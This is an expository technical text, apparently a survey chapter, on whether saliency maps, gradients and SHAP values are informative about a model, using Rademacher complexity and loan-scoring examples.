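Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the experiment. They built simple tasks and found that some of the earlier conclusions might be artefacts of the original tasks, with little bearing on the saliency methods. Drawing on their work, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failed test shows only that, for this combination of method and task, the network's built-in tendencies are strong enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It does not show that the method is insensitive to weights in general. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomisation from the output layer downwards.

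*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and confirmed part of the original pattern. Every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during the backward calculation was sensitive to randomisation. Guided backpropagation does modify them. The paper also suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map could be noise.

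Other researchers designed a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified version of gradient × input that is much more sensitive to the weights, so the outline of a digit disappears from the map when the network has learned from random labels.

The randomisation test is still in use, but passing it does not show that a map highlights the pixels that mattered. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between maps from before and after randomisation and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and printed the noise as a map would also pass, because its maps would change completely with the weights.

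### How the test differs from the definition

Günther and colleagues cite the 2018 experiment as a precedent for requiring an explanation to add something to the prediction. But the experiment does not test for triviality as they define it. It compares the trained network with only a few altered ones, while the definition covers every candidate in F. It also lets the prediction change. A network with random weights will usually give the image a different score, so it is not in F_predict and the receiver has already excluded it. An explanation that only restates the prediction would therefore pass the test, because the score changes with the weights, even though it is the plainest example of a trivial explanation.

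This second problem is simple to solve for the methods in the table. Most networks add a constant, called a bias, to each class score in the final layer. These constants can be adjusted in the randomised network until its scores for the image match those of the original. Adding a constant to a score does not change its slopes, so all six methods return the same maps as before. The randomised network is now in F_predict. If its map differs from the original network's map, the explanation excludes it. One such network is enough to make the explanation non-trivial, provided that F contains it.

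A failed test does not prove that a method is trivial. The test measured how similar two maps were, but by definition a method is trivial only if the maps are identical. Two maps from guided backpropagation may look the same and still differ slightly in some pixels, and a receiver with the exact pixel values could use that difference to exclude a model. The experiment showed that the difference was too small to help anyone who judges the maps by eye.

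Even with the scores matched, passing the test rules out only random networks, and someone asking why an accurate classifier answered "bird" does not suspect that its weights are random. Random networks are close to the "stupid functions" in the warning, and the same objection applies when researchers use them as controls for claims about language models. A harder test would compare two accurate classifiers that both answer "bird", one because of the animal and the other because of the branch it is sitting on, and check whether their maps differ.

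## Gradients: what a slope at one point excludes

If two accurate classifiers both label a picture "bird" but have different gradients at that picture, the gradient of one rules out the other. That makes the gradient a non-trivial explanation, but a receiver may still have no idea how the model would classify any other picture. Günther and colleagues worked out for which classes of candidate models this is the case.

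The gradient of a model f at x₀ is a list of slopes, one for each of the d input features:

∇f(x₀) = ( ∂f/∂x⁽¹⁾(x₀), …, ∂f/∂x⁽ᵈ⁾(x₀) ).

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. Suppose a loan score has a slope of 0.5 in savings, measured in units of €10,000. Another €100 is 0.01 units, so it raises the score by about 0.005. But the gradient doesn't specify how small a change must be for this approximation to hold.

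Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all fit a linear model to f in some neighbourhood of x₀. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the misfit. The plain gradient is the extreme case, where the neighbourhood shrinks to x₀. Han and colleagues also proved that an explanation that fits f well in one neighbourhood fits it badly in some other one, unless f belongs to the class of simple models.

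Günther and colleagues study the plain gradient because many of their negative results then carry over to anything calculated from it, such as a ranking of the features by slope. Candidates with the same gradient also have the same ranking, so the ranking cannot exclude a candidate that the gradient allows.

### A zero slope on a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings are above €5,000, and gives the same output to all inputs that reach the same leaf. All slopes are therefore zero within a leaf. At a split where the output jumps, no gradient exists, and the procedure reports that instead. Let F contain all trees of depth 3, which apply up to three tests in a row, each on one feature. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, an applicant practically never falls exactly on a split, so the explanation is a list of zeros.

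This excludes only the trees whose output jumps exactly at x₀. If the applicant has €4,200 in savings, one such tree refuses everyone with €4,200 or less and lends to everyone with more. These trees are in F_predict, so the explanation is non-trivial.

It is not informative, because every excluded tree has a near-copy that survives. Take a random sample of applicants with coin-toss labels, and the tree that splits at €4,200. Move the split up slightly, by so little that no sampled applicant has savings between the old threshold and the new one. The applicant in question stays on her side of the split and now lies inside a leaf, so the new tree gives her the same prediction and has zero slopes there. Everyone in the sample goes down the same branch as before, so the new tree also gets the same score. If several splits run through x₀, the same repair works for each of them. The best score in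 F_explain therefore equals the best score in F_predict, and so does the complexity. (The published proof lets the split move in either direction, but moving it down could send x₀ to a different leaf and change its prediction.)

With the sixteen loan rules, any exclusion lowered the complexity once n was large enough, but here no n is large enough because there is always a gap between x₀ and the nearest sampled applicant.

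A receiver who assigns probabilities to the candidates would also learn nothing if her beliefs about where each split falls follow a continuous distribution. She would then give zero probability to a split at exactly €4,200, so she would already be certain that the gradient was zero before she saw it. She would learn something if the applicant had exactly €5,000 and she suspected the lender of using round thresholds.

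### Straight lines and nearly straight lines

Linear functions have the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. The gradient is w at every input. A receiver who knows that the model is linear can therefore read w from the gradient, calculate b = f(x₀) − w·x₀ and recover the whole model. F_explain contains only f and has complexity 0.

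F_predict has positive complexity. With one feature, it contains all the lines through the point (x₀, f(x₀)), up to some maximum steepness. If all the sampled inputs lie to the right of x₀ and all their labels are +1, a line slightly steeper than f scores higher than f. Such a sample has positive probability for every n, so the gradient is always informative.

Weaker versions of the explanation also work on linear functions. Günther and colleagues show that it is enough to report which feature has the largest slope and the absolute value of that slope. A receiver who knows x₀ can also recover the slopes from gradient × input by dividing by each feature's value, except where that value is 0.

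The gradient is also informative if the model consists of linear pieces and the receiver knows where each piece begins and ends. With positive probability, all the sampled inputs fall into the same piece as x₀, where the problem is the same as for a single linear function. If she doesn't know the boundaries, a candidate might have a tiny piece around x₀ whose slope is unrelated to the slopes of the neighboring pieces.

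Günther and colleagues allow for a little noise by considering all differentiable functions that stay within some small distance ε of a linear function. These functions look like straight lines on a graph, but their slope at any given point can be almost anything. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a line changes its height by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10 in either direction. With this term added, a score that rises with slope 0.5 could have a slope of −9.5 at x₀.

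The gradient is non-trivial over this class because it excludes every candidate with a different slope at x₀, but it is not informative. We can give any excluded candidate the required slope by bending it only within an interval around x₀ that contains no sampled input. Because the candidate was strictly within ε of its line, a small enough bend keeps it in the class.

The receiver has better ways to find the trend. The difference between two predictions at inputs one unit apart gives the slope of the underlying line to within 0.002 when ε is 0.001. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, would also help. With one feature and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, wiggles of height 0.001 can shift the average slope by at most about 0.008. Günther and colleagues expect their negative results to hold for smoothed gradients if the smoothing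 covers only a small neighbourhood. They leave open whether these results hold for integrated gradients, which cover larger parts of the input space.

### Replacing a model near one point

Their main negative result on gradients concerns the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof shows that every candidate in F_predict has a stand-in in F_explain that does equally well on the sample:

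1. Draw n inputs and toss a coin for each label. Take any candidate g in F_predict, for instance one whose gradient at x₀ differs from f's.
2. Choose a radius ε so small that no sampled input lies within ε of x₀. This is practically always possible, because the data distribution is continuous.
3. Construct a new function g̃. Within ε/2 of x₀, it equals f. Further away than ε, it equals g. In between, let it be a weighted average of f and g whose weights shift smoothly from one to the other.
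4. At x₀, g̃ has the same value and the same gradient as f, so it belongs to F_explain. At the sampled inputs it has the same outputs as g, so it gets the same score.

A weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 stays in that range, so g̃ is still in the class. The best scores in F_explain and F_predict are therefore equal for almost every sample and all labels, and the two sets have the same Rademacher complexity for every n.

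The stretch that changes can be tiny. If 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the one nearest to x₀ is typically about 0.0005 away. The replacement then affects about a thousandth of the interval, or about a millionth with a million inputs.

Since g̃ equals f on a whole neighbourhood of x₀, it also has the same higher derivatives there, which is more than the theorem requires. Even if a lender published every derivative of its model at x₀, the explanation would still be non-informative over this class.

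The gradient is a trivial explanation when f(x₀) = 1, the highest value allowed. Every candidate in F_predict then has a maximum at x₀, and a differentiable function has zero slope at a maximum inside the input space, so all the candidates have the same gradient. The same happens at −1. These cases are exceptions to Günther and colleagues' statement that the gradient is non-trivial in this setting for every f.

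The candidates that a gradient excludes may behave like f in every way the receiver cares about. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any yes-or-no classifier, one can construct another that gives the same answer to every input but has arbitrarily different gradients, except in an arbitrarily small region around the decision boundary. An applicant who is refused a loan and sees the gradient of one of these models can rule out the other, though both would approve the same people.

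*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a simple way to change the gradients of a network's raw scores without changing its predictions, when the network has several classes. The network computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides e^z for one class by the sum of e^z over all classes. Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The slopes of the logits change by the slopes of q, which can be anything. If q is 0 at x₀, the logits there are also unchanged, and the altered network is in F_predict. A gradient calculated from the logits can therefore exclude a network that gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, while a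 gradient calculated from the probabilities cannot.

### Polynomials of any degree

The local replacement does not work for polynomials, because two polynomials that agree on even a small neighbourhood of x₀ agree everywhere. One might therefore expect the gradient at x₀ to exclude more models when the models are polynomials.

It is not, if the polynomials can have any degree. Günther and colleagues consider all polynomials with outputs between −1 and 1 on a bounded input space. Given any sample with any labels, there is a polynomial of high enough degree that has the required value and gradient at x₀ and comes as close as one likes to each label. Coming arbitrarily close is enough for F_explain to have the maximum complexity of 1, so the gradient is not informative. (The exception for outputs of exactly 1 or −1 applies here too.)

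Each polynomial is rigid, but the class contains so many that for every excluded polynomial, another that is not excluded matches it on the given sample. The two may differ greatly at other inputs.

### Slopes that change slowly

The examples suggest what a receiver needs to know before a gradient can be informative. Suppose that for every candidate g the slopes never exceed a limit α, and that they change at a limited rate β:

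‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ α and ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which for a single feature is its size without the sign. At distance t from x₀, the slope of a candidate in F_explain can differ from the reported slope by at most βt. Adding up these differences from 0 to a distance h gives at most βh²/2. All the remaining candidates therefore satisfy

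g(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀), give or take (β/2)‖x − x₀‖².

For example, suppose a model has one feature, and at x₀ its prediction is 0.4 and its slope is 0.5. Its slope is never more than 1 in size and changes at a rate of at most 2. At x₀ + 0.1, the straight-line estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, with an error of at most (2/2) × 0.1² = 0.01, so the model's output lies between 0.44 and 0.46. Without the slope at x₀, the receiver would know only that the output lies between 0.3 and 0.5, because it could rise or fall by up to 0.1.

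| Distance to the right of x₀ | Range from the prediction alone | Range from the prediction and the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.4049 to 0.4051 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.4625 to 0.5875 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8375 |

(The upper value in the last row also uses the limit of 1 on the slope.) If the lender grants a loan whenever the score is positive, the prediction alone guarantees approval for applicants up to 0.4 away from x₀. Adding the slope extends this range to about 0.96 to the right and 0.46 to the left.

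Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative over the class of all functions that obey the two limits, for every n. They compare each remaining candidate g with its mirror image, 2f(x₀) − g(x), which has the same value at x₀ and the opposite slope. Just to the right of x₀, the model with slope 0.5 must rise and its mirror image must fall. If all the sampled inputs are in this stretch and have the label −1, the mirror image scores higher than any function in F_explain. When the slope at x₀ is zero, the mirror image has the same slope, so they use a candidate with a non-zero slope instead.

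The argument works for any excluded candidate with the right prediction, because two functions with different slopes at x₀ and limited curvature must separate on one side of x₀. So if all candidates share the same two limits, every non-trivial gradient is informative, and the two notions coincide.

The result also covers polynomials whose degree is at most D and whose coefficients are at most M in size. On a bounded input space, the slopes of such a polynomial and the rates at which they change are sums of a limited number of terms of limited size, so the same α and β can be used for every polynomial in the class. Günther and colleagues have already proved that gradients are informative for a larger class that contains these polynomials, so they conclude that gradients are informative here too.

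That last step does not follow, because the linear functions with a slope of exactly 1 are also part of a class with these limits, and for them the gradient is trivial. The gradient is non-trivial only if F_predict contains a polynomial with a different gradient from f. It nearly always does, but there are exceptions. Among the lines b + wx on the interval from 0 to 1, with b and w at most 1 in absolute value, only 1 + x has the value 1.5 at x = 0.5, so a receiver who sees that prediction already knows the model and learns nothing from its slope.

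### Why a limit on the slopes is not enough

Günther and colleagues first considered limiting only the size of the slopes, but found that this does not make gradients informative. In the example, the receiver might know that no slope is steeper than 1 but not how fast slopes change. After she learns that the slope at x₀ is 0.5, the output at a distance of 0.1 can still lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The output could have slope 0.5 at x₀, turn down almost immediately and fall with a slope close to −1 the rest of the way.

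With one feature, any candidate g that has the right prediction but the wrong slope at x₀ can be given the required slope there by changing its slope only between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. The slope changes by at most 2α over a distance of ε on each side, so outside this interval the new function is g shifted up or down by at most 2αε. As ε shrinks, the shift goes to zero and the new function's score approaches g's. The suprema of F_explain and F_predict are therefore equal.

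The output of a model in this class can't change by more than α per unit of distance. A receiver can use this limit and the prediction at x₀ to work out a range for the model's output at any nearby point, and the gradient does not narrow that range.

### How a larger class destroys informativeness

Enlarging F never makes a non-trivial explanation trivial, but it can make an informative one non-informative, because some of the new candidates may fit the explanation and reach scores that only excluded candidates could reach before.

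If the candidate models are only the lines with a slope of exactly 1, the gradient is trivial. If they include all lines up to some steepness, the gradient becomes informative, because it excludes the steeper lines and no remaining candidate can match their best scores. If lines with tiny wiggles are added too, the gradient still excludes the steeper straight lines, but F_explain now includes near-copies of them that have slope 1 at x₀ and are just as steep everywhere else. The complexity then no longer falls, although the model, the input and the reported slope are the same in all three cases.

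A developer who reports a gradient as evidence about a model therefore has to argue that the class F is neither so small that the receiver already knew the answer nor so large that she can draw no conclusion about any other input.

Few people would describe a real neural network as just any differentiable function, but it isn't safe to assume that its slopes change slowly either. Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Their slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off, and no finite β covers a jump. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) asked whether the grainy look of gradient maps is noise or a property of the network. They trained networks with smoothed versions of ReLU on small pictures of clothing and on photographs, repeating each run with ten random seeds. The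 closer the activation was to ordinary ReLU, the grainier the maps were on average.

The graininess reflects, at least in part, how abruptly the network's output changes. SmoothGrad and GradCAM produce smoother maps, but Mehrpanah and colleagues treat these as explanations of a smoother surrogate and measure how far they depart from the original network. Smoothing the activation before training makes the model itself smoother, so its plain gradient becomes simpler without a surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not measure β, so their results do not show how much a receiver could infer from any of these gradients. The results do fit a pattern that Günther and colleagues point out in earlier work on images. Ordinary classifiers often have gradients too noisy for people to interpret, while classifiers that resist small changes to the input frequently have interpretable ones.

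### Slopes with a guarantee

If the receiver does not know how fast the slopes change, the provider can tell her. Günther and colleagues define an r-δ-locally stable explanation as a triple of the ordinary explanation, a radius r and a rate δ, with the guarantee that

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖ for all x and y within r of x₀.

For gradients, this means that the slopes change at a rate of at most δ within the radius r. The guarantee does not apply outside that radius. It concerns changes to the input while the model stays the same. Günther and colleagues distinguish this from robustness, which concerns changes to the model, the data distribution or the settings of the explanation procedure.

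Suppose the lender reports a slope of 0.5 with r = 0.1 and δ = 2, and the receiver knows only that slopes are at most 1. She can infer that the output at a distance of 0.1 is between 0.44 and 0.46. This is the same range as before, but she did not have to know in advance that the model was smooth. She also learns a little about inputs beyond the radius. The slope may change abruptly there, but the output can move by at most another 0.1 between distances of 0.1 and 0.2, so at 0.2 it is between 0.34 and 0.56. From the prediction alone, she could infer only that it was between 0.2 and 0.6.

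Locally stable gradients are informative over the class of all differentiable functions with slopes of at most α, although plain gradients are not. The proof uses samples in which every input falls within a radius r of x₀. Such samples have positive probability however small r is, and within that radius the remaining candidates satisfy the same limits as in the theorem about slowly changing slopes.

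Some of the new information comes from the guarantee rather than the slope. Suppose the lender gave r and δ but not the slope, and two inputs were drawn, one slightly to the left of x₀ and one slightly to the right, both with the label +1. Without the guarantee, the best candidate is a narrow V with its point almost exactly at x₀, rising steeply on both sides. The guarantee excludes this V because its slope changes too fast, so the guarantee alone lowers the complexity from n = 2 on.

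The same addition would make the zero gradient of a decision tree informative. If the lender guarantees that all slopes are zero within a radius r of the applicant, then no jump lies within r and everybody in that region gets the same score. The applicant then learns something about other applicants, which she could not learn from a list of zeros at one point.

The provider has to establish such a guarantee for every pair of inputs within the radius to issue it honestly, and the receiver has to trust the provider or check for herself. The provider also has to disclose the size of the radius. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about counterfactuals, for which most people would probably consider stability under only tiny changes useless. In the theorem about gradients, any positive radius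 is enough.

### How much information a strict reduction contains

One can object that the positive results guarantee very little, because any drop in complexity counts, however small. For example, the theorem about slowly changing slopes applies to every finite β, including values so large that the slope could reverse within a millionth of a unit.

The one-feature example shows the size of the reduction. For n = 1, the best candidate is the one with the highest output at the sampled input if the label is +1, and the one with the lowest if it is −1. The Rademacher complexity is therefore half the width of the range of possible outputs, averaged over the inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly up to a distance of 1 on either side of x₀, and the candidates' slopes are at most 1 in magnitude. Before the explanation, the complexity is 0.5 for every β, and the possible outputs at a distance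 of 0.1 from x₀ range from 0.3 to 0.5. The table gives the values once the receiver knows that the slope at x₀ is 0.5.

| Limit on the rate of change (β) | Range at distance 0.1 | Complexity at n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | exactly 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.2604 |
| 20 | 0.3563 to 0.4938 | 0.4695 |
| 200 | 0.3056 to 0.4994 | 0.4969 |
| 2,000 | 0.3006 to 0.4999 | 0.4997 |
| no limit | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

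For large β, the reduction is roughly 0.6/β. At β = 2,000, the explanation still meets the definition of informative, but the range at a distance of 0.1 is nearly as wide as it was without the slope. The explanation stops counting as informative only in the last row, although for practical purposes most of the information is lost by the fourth.

Günther and colleagues concede that how informative gradients are depends on β. Gradients are very informative at β = 0, "still somewhat informative" at finite β, and entirely uninformative as β goes to infinity. They leave open which values of β still allow a useful explanation. They add that it isn't obvious which classes count as simple, since other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. A class with a small β can evidently still contain models that perform difficult tasks.

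This weakens the positive theorems more than the negative ones, because the size of the fall in complexity matters only when complexity does fall. In that case, a developer who wants to rely on the gradient still has to give a value for β, or values for r and δ, and show that the resulting ranges are narrow enough for the decision at hand.

Other proposals also measure amounts, but they answer somewhat different questions. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) measures information in bits for methods such as LIME, which hide random parts of an input and observe how the output changes. It treats each query to the model as one use of a noisy communication channel and derives limits on when a procedure can reliably identify the right explanation. These limits concern the information the procedure needs to find the explanation, not what a receiver can infer about f once she has it.

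*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and tests how well they perform. In one comparison, the original black-box model reached an AUC of 0.917, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The predictor derived from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The gap of 0.022 measures how much performance someone would lose by relying on the explanations instead of the model. Unlike the strict inequality, this gives an amount, but it depends on the data and the prediction task, and the paper notes that it does not measure whether a person could understand the explanations.

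## Shapley values: a summary of the whole model that may still say little

Shapley values depend on much more of the model than a gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour right beside x₀. To explain one applicant's score, SHAP combines some of her features with other people's and averages the model's output over the combinations. SHAP may therefore be informative where a gradient is not, but drawing on more of the model does not guarantee this.

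### How SHAP divides up a prediction

For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the remaining features are drawn at random from the data. It equals the model's average output E[f(X)] when S is empty, written v(∅), and the prediction f(x₀) when S contains every feature.

This is interventional SHAP, the version in the most widely used software package. It draws the remaining features without regard to the applicant's values for the features in S, whereas observational SHAP draws them only from people who share those values.

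SHAP starts from v(∅), adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the average. It then averages these changes over every order in which the features could come. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ over all S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In every order, the changes add up to the whole distance from v(∅) to f(x₀), so the Shapley values do too:

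Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = f(x₀) − E[f(X)].

Under the efficiency rule, the Shapley values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output. Suppose a lender's model uses income and savings. It gives an applicant a score of 0.8, and her Shapley values are 0.3 for income and 0.1 for savings. The model's average output must then be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The explanation rules out every candidate model with a different average, so it is non-trivial unless the receiver already knew the average and everything else the values reveal.

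With two features, subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives Φ₁ − Φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}). The receiver learns that fixing the applicant's income produces an average 0.2 higher than fixing her savings, but not what the two averages are. They could be 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 0.3, and the Shapley values would be the same.

The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. With three features, and v₁₂ as shorthand for v({1, 2}), the first Shapley value is

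Φ₁ = ⅓(v₁ − v(∅)) + ⅙(v₁₂ − v₂) + ⅙(v₁₃ − v₃) + ⅓(f(x₀) − v₂₃).

The equations for Φ₂ and Φ₃ contain the same seven unknown averages: v(∅), v₁, v₂, v₃, v₁₂, v₁₃ and v₂₃. The three equations leave four of them free. With d features there are d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns, so with twenty features there are 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns.

If the candidate class is small, the equations can identify the model even when there are too few of them to do so in general. The table gives the Shapley values for the refused applicant under each of the eight loan rules still possible, with +1 for grant and −1 for refuse.

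| Rule | Value for job | Value for savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 (the actual rule) | −1 | 0 |
| 13 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

No two rows are the same, so the two numbers identify the lender's rule and provide all 3 bits of information. Two equations are enough to determine the three unknown outcomes here because each outcome could only be +1 or −1.

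### When the average limits the candidates

For larger classes, whether SHAP is informative depends largely on what the receiver can do with the average output of 0.4. Suppose that a large enough random sample reproduces every candidate's average at once, to within a small error, which learning theorists call uniform convergence. If all the coin tosses come up +1, each candidate's score is its average output on the sample. Every model in F_explain then scores about 0.4, while candidates in F_predict with a higher average get a higher score. (If no candidate has a higher average, the same argument works with all labels −1.) This run of labels is rare but has positive probability, so SHAP is informative for large enough n if the candidates in F_predict do not all have the same average.

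Günther and colleagues prove two results of this kind by other methods. The first is the theorem about functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, with outputs between −1 and 1. If a sample has a point in every cell except the one containing x₀, fitting all the labels leaves no choice about the function's values, so the labels determine its average. Some labels produce the wrong average, and no function in F_explain can fit them.

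With four equally likely cells, for instance, an average of 0.4 means that the four outputs add up to 1.6. The applicant's cell accounts for 0.8, so the other three add up to 0.8. If the sample has one point in each of those three cells, all labeled +1, every function in F_explain scores 0.8/3, or about 0.27, while some function in F_predict scores 1.

If d features are each divided into k equal intervals, the theorem guarantees a drop once the number of sampled inputs, n, is at least kᵈ − 1. For ten features with ten intervals each, that is almost ten billion inputs.

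The second result concerns decision trees of depth at most K, which have at most 2ᴷ leaves. The proof uses a sample of points close to x₀, with labels that alternate so often that a tree needs all its leaves to fit them. The tree then has no splits left for the rest of the input space, so its output there depends on the outermost sampled points. Those points therefore largely determine the tree's average output, and the labels can be chosen to make that average wrong. SHAP is informative for all n above some threshold, which may depend on the model and on x₀.

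### Trees of unlimited depth

Uniform convergence fails when tree depth is unlimited. However large the sample, some tree has an average output of 0.4 and still outputs +1 at every sampled input. Günther and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP is not informative over the class of all trees with outputs between −1 and 1.

The proof starts with any tree in F_explain and a random sample with coin-toss labels. It puts a tiny box around each sampled input and changes the tree's output there to match the label. This shifts the average slightly, so the proof adjusts the output in a region away from the boxes to restore it.

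Suppose there are 1,000 sampled applicants and each box contains a billionth of the population. The changes then shift the average by at most 0.000002. If the other region contains a tenth of the population, its output has to move by at most 0.00002 to compensate.

The remaining averages in the SHAP formula use combinations that keep at least one of the applicant's exact values, such as an income of €31,407.22. If the data distribution is continuous, a random applicant practically never shares an exact value with her. The boxes and the region of adjustment can therefore avoid all such combinations, and the altered tree keeps the original tree's Shapley values. The altered tree fits every label, so F_explain has the maximum complexity of 1.

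SHAP uses the whole model, but information about most of the input space enters the explanation through one number. A flexible enough model class can match that number and still make any predictions on a finite sample.

The published theorem omits an exception. If the model's average output is 1, the highest value allowed, the model must output 1 almost everywhere. The efficiency rule gives this average, so F_explain has complexity 0 and SHAP is very informative. The same is true if the average is −1.

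### Applicants who do not exist

SHAP can also be uninformative over a simple class of models if it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that are always equal, as when a lender records the same income from two sources, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The candidate models are constant on each cell of a known k × k grid, and the receiver already knows that each candidate's average over the data is 0.

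To calculate the Shapley values, SHAP keeps the first income figure and draws the second from other people. The model then scores an applicant who earns €20,000 according to one record and €60,000 according to the other. A candidate's outputs in such off-diagonal cells affect its Shapley values but not its output for any real applicant. We can therefore change any candidate in F_predict off the diagonal until it has the reported Shapley values, without changing its score on any sample.

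For k of at least 2, the explanation is non-trivial, because it excludes candidates with other values off the diagonal. But it does not lower the complexity for any n. This second result depends on the assumption that the receiver already knows the average. Otherwise SHAP would reveal the average, and because the average depends only on real applicants, the explanation would be informative for large enough n.

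A dishonest provider can use the same freedom to change the reported values, by altering how the model treats impossible applicants without affecting any real decision.

### Additive models: is the definition too strict?

The negative result that is hardest to accept concerns generalized additive models, in which each feature makes a separate contribution:

g(x) = g₁(x⁽¹⁾) + … + g_d(x⁽ᵈ⁾).

For these models, each Shapley value is the feature's contribution at x₀ minus its average contribution, Φⱼ = gⱼ(x₀⁽ʲ⁾) − E[gⱼ(X⁽ʲ⁾)]. Günther and colleagues themselves call these models the prime example of a class on which SHAP should count as successful. The Shapley values also give an equation for every set S of features, because v(S) is the model's average plus the Shapley values of the features in S. In the running example, fixing the applicant's income must give an average of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and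 fixing her savings must give 0.5.

Even so, SHAP is not informative if each contribution can be a tree of any depth. To see why, suppose that, measured from their own averages, the income contribution ranges from −0.7 to 0.4 and the savings contribution from −0.7 to 0.2. The average output is 0.4, so the highest possible output is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 and the lowest is 0.4 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −1.

Now draw a sample with random labels. In a tiny interval around the income of each person labelled +1, set the income contribution to its maximum, and around the income of each person labelled −1, set it to its minimum. Do the same for savings. Everyone in the sample then gets an output equal to their label. At the applicant's own income and savings, the contributions stay at 0.3 and 0.1, and small corrections elsewhere keep the averages in place. (The published proof changes only one feature's contribution,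 which can push the outputs for other people above 1 or below −1. Changing all the contributions together avoids this.)

Whether the definition is too strict here depends on what the receiver wants to know. If she asks how much her income added to her score compared with the average income, 0.3 is a complete and correct answer. If she asks what would happen if she earned €100 more, she has learned nothing, because the income contribution may jump just above her income. She would need a further assumption, such as that a higher income never lowers the score. Income would then contribute at least 0.3 to the score of anyone who earns more than she does.

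The definition also does not account for the guarantee that every model in F_explain has an average output of 0.4, which Shapley values do provide. If the lender scores 1,000 randomly chosen new applicants, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, implies that their average score will lie between 0.3 and 0.5 with probability at least 98.6%. This holds for deep trees as well as additive models, and an auditor comparing two lenders could use it.

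Rademacher complexity does not capture this guarantee because the candidate can be chosen after the sample is drawn. For each sample there is a tree that fits it perfectly, but no single tree perfectly fits most samples. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far, in the case of SHAP, when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations of models that may be complex. The receiver still cannot deduce the output for any particular further applicant.

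### Can the user do better than guess?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) starts from a specific question about the model instead of a general measure of complexity. The question might be whether raising a feature a little would increase or reduce the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all.

Two small trees show the difficulty. The score depends only on income. All applicants are ranked by income from 0 to 1, and the applicant in question is at 0.5.

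| Income rank | Score under tree A | Score under tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Both trees give the applicant 0.8 and have an average of 0.4, so her Shapley values are 0.4 for income and 0 for everything else. If her income rose to rank 0.7, her score would improve under tree A, but she would be refused under tree B. A positive Shapley value for income shows that her present income is better for her than the average income, but it doesn't show whether a higher income would be better still.

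Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income near x₀" and "the output falls with income near x₀". The user sees only the attributions, the numbers that the method assigns to the features, and may use any rule to decide, including a random one. Specificity is the lowest probability that she keeps the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that she rejects the first hypothesis, over all models for which the second is true. If she decides by tossing a fair coin, both are 0.5 and add up to 1.

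The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* is the efficiency rule, with the average taken over a chosen baseline of inputs. *Linearity* means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients usually use a single blank input as the baseline.

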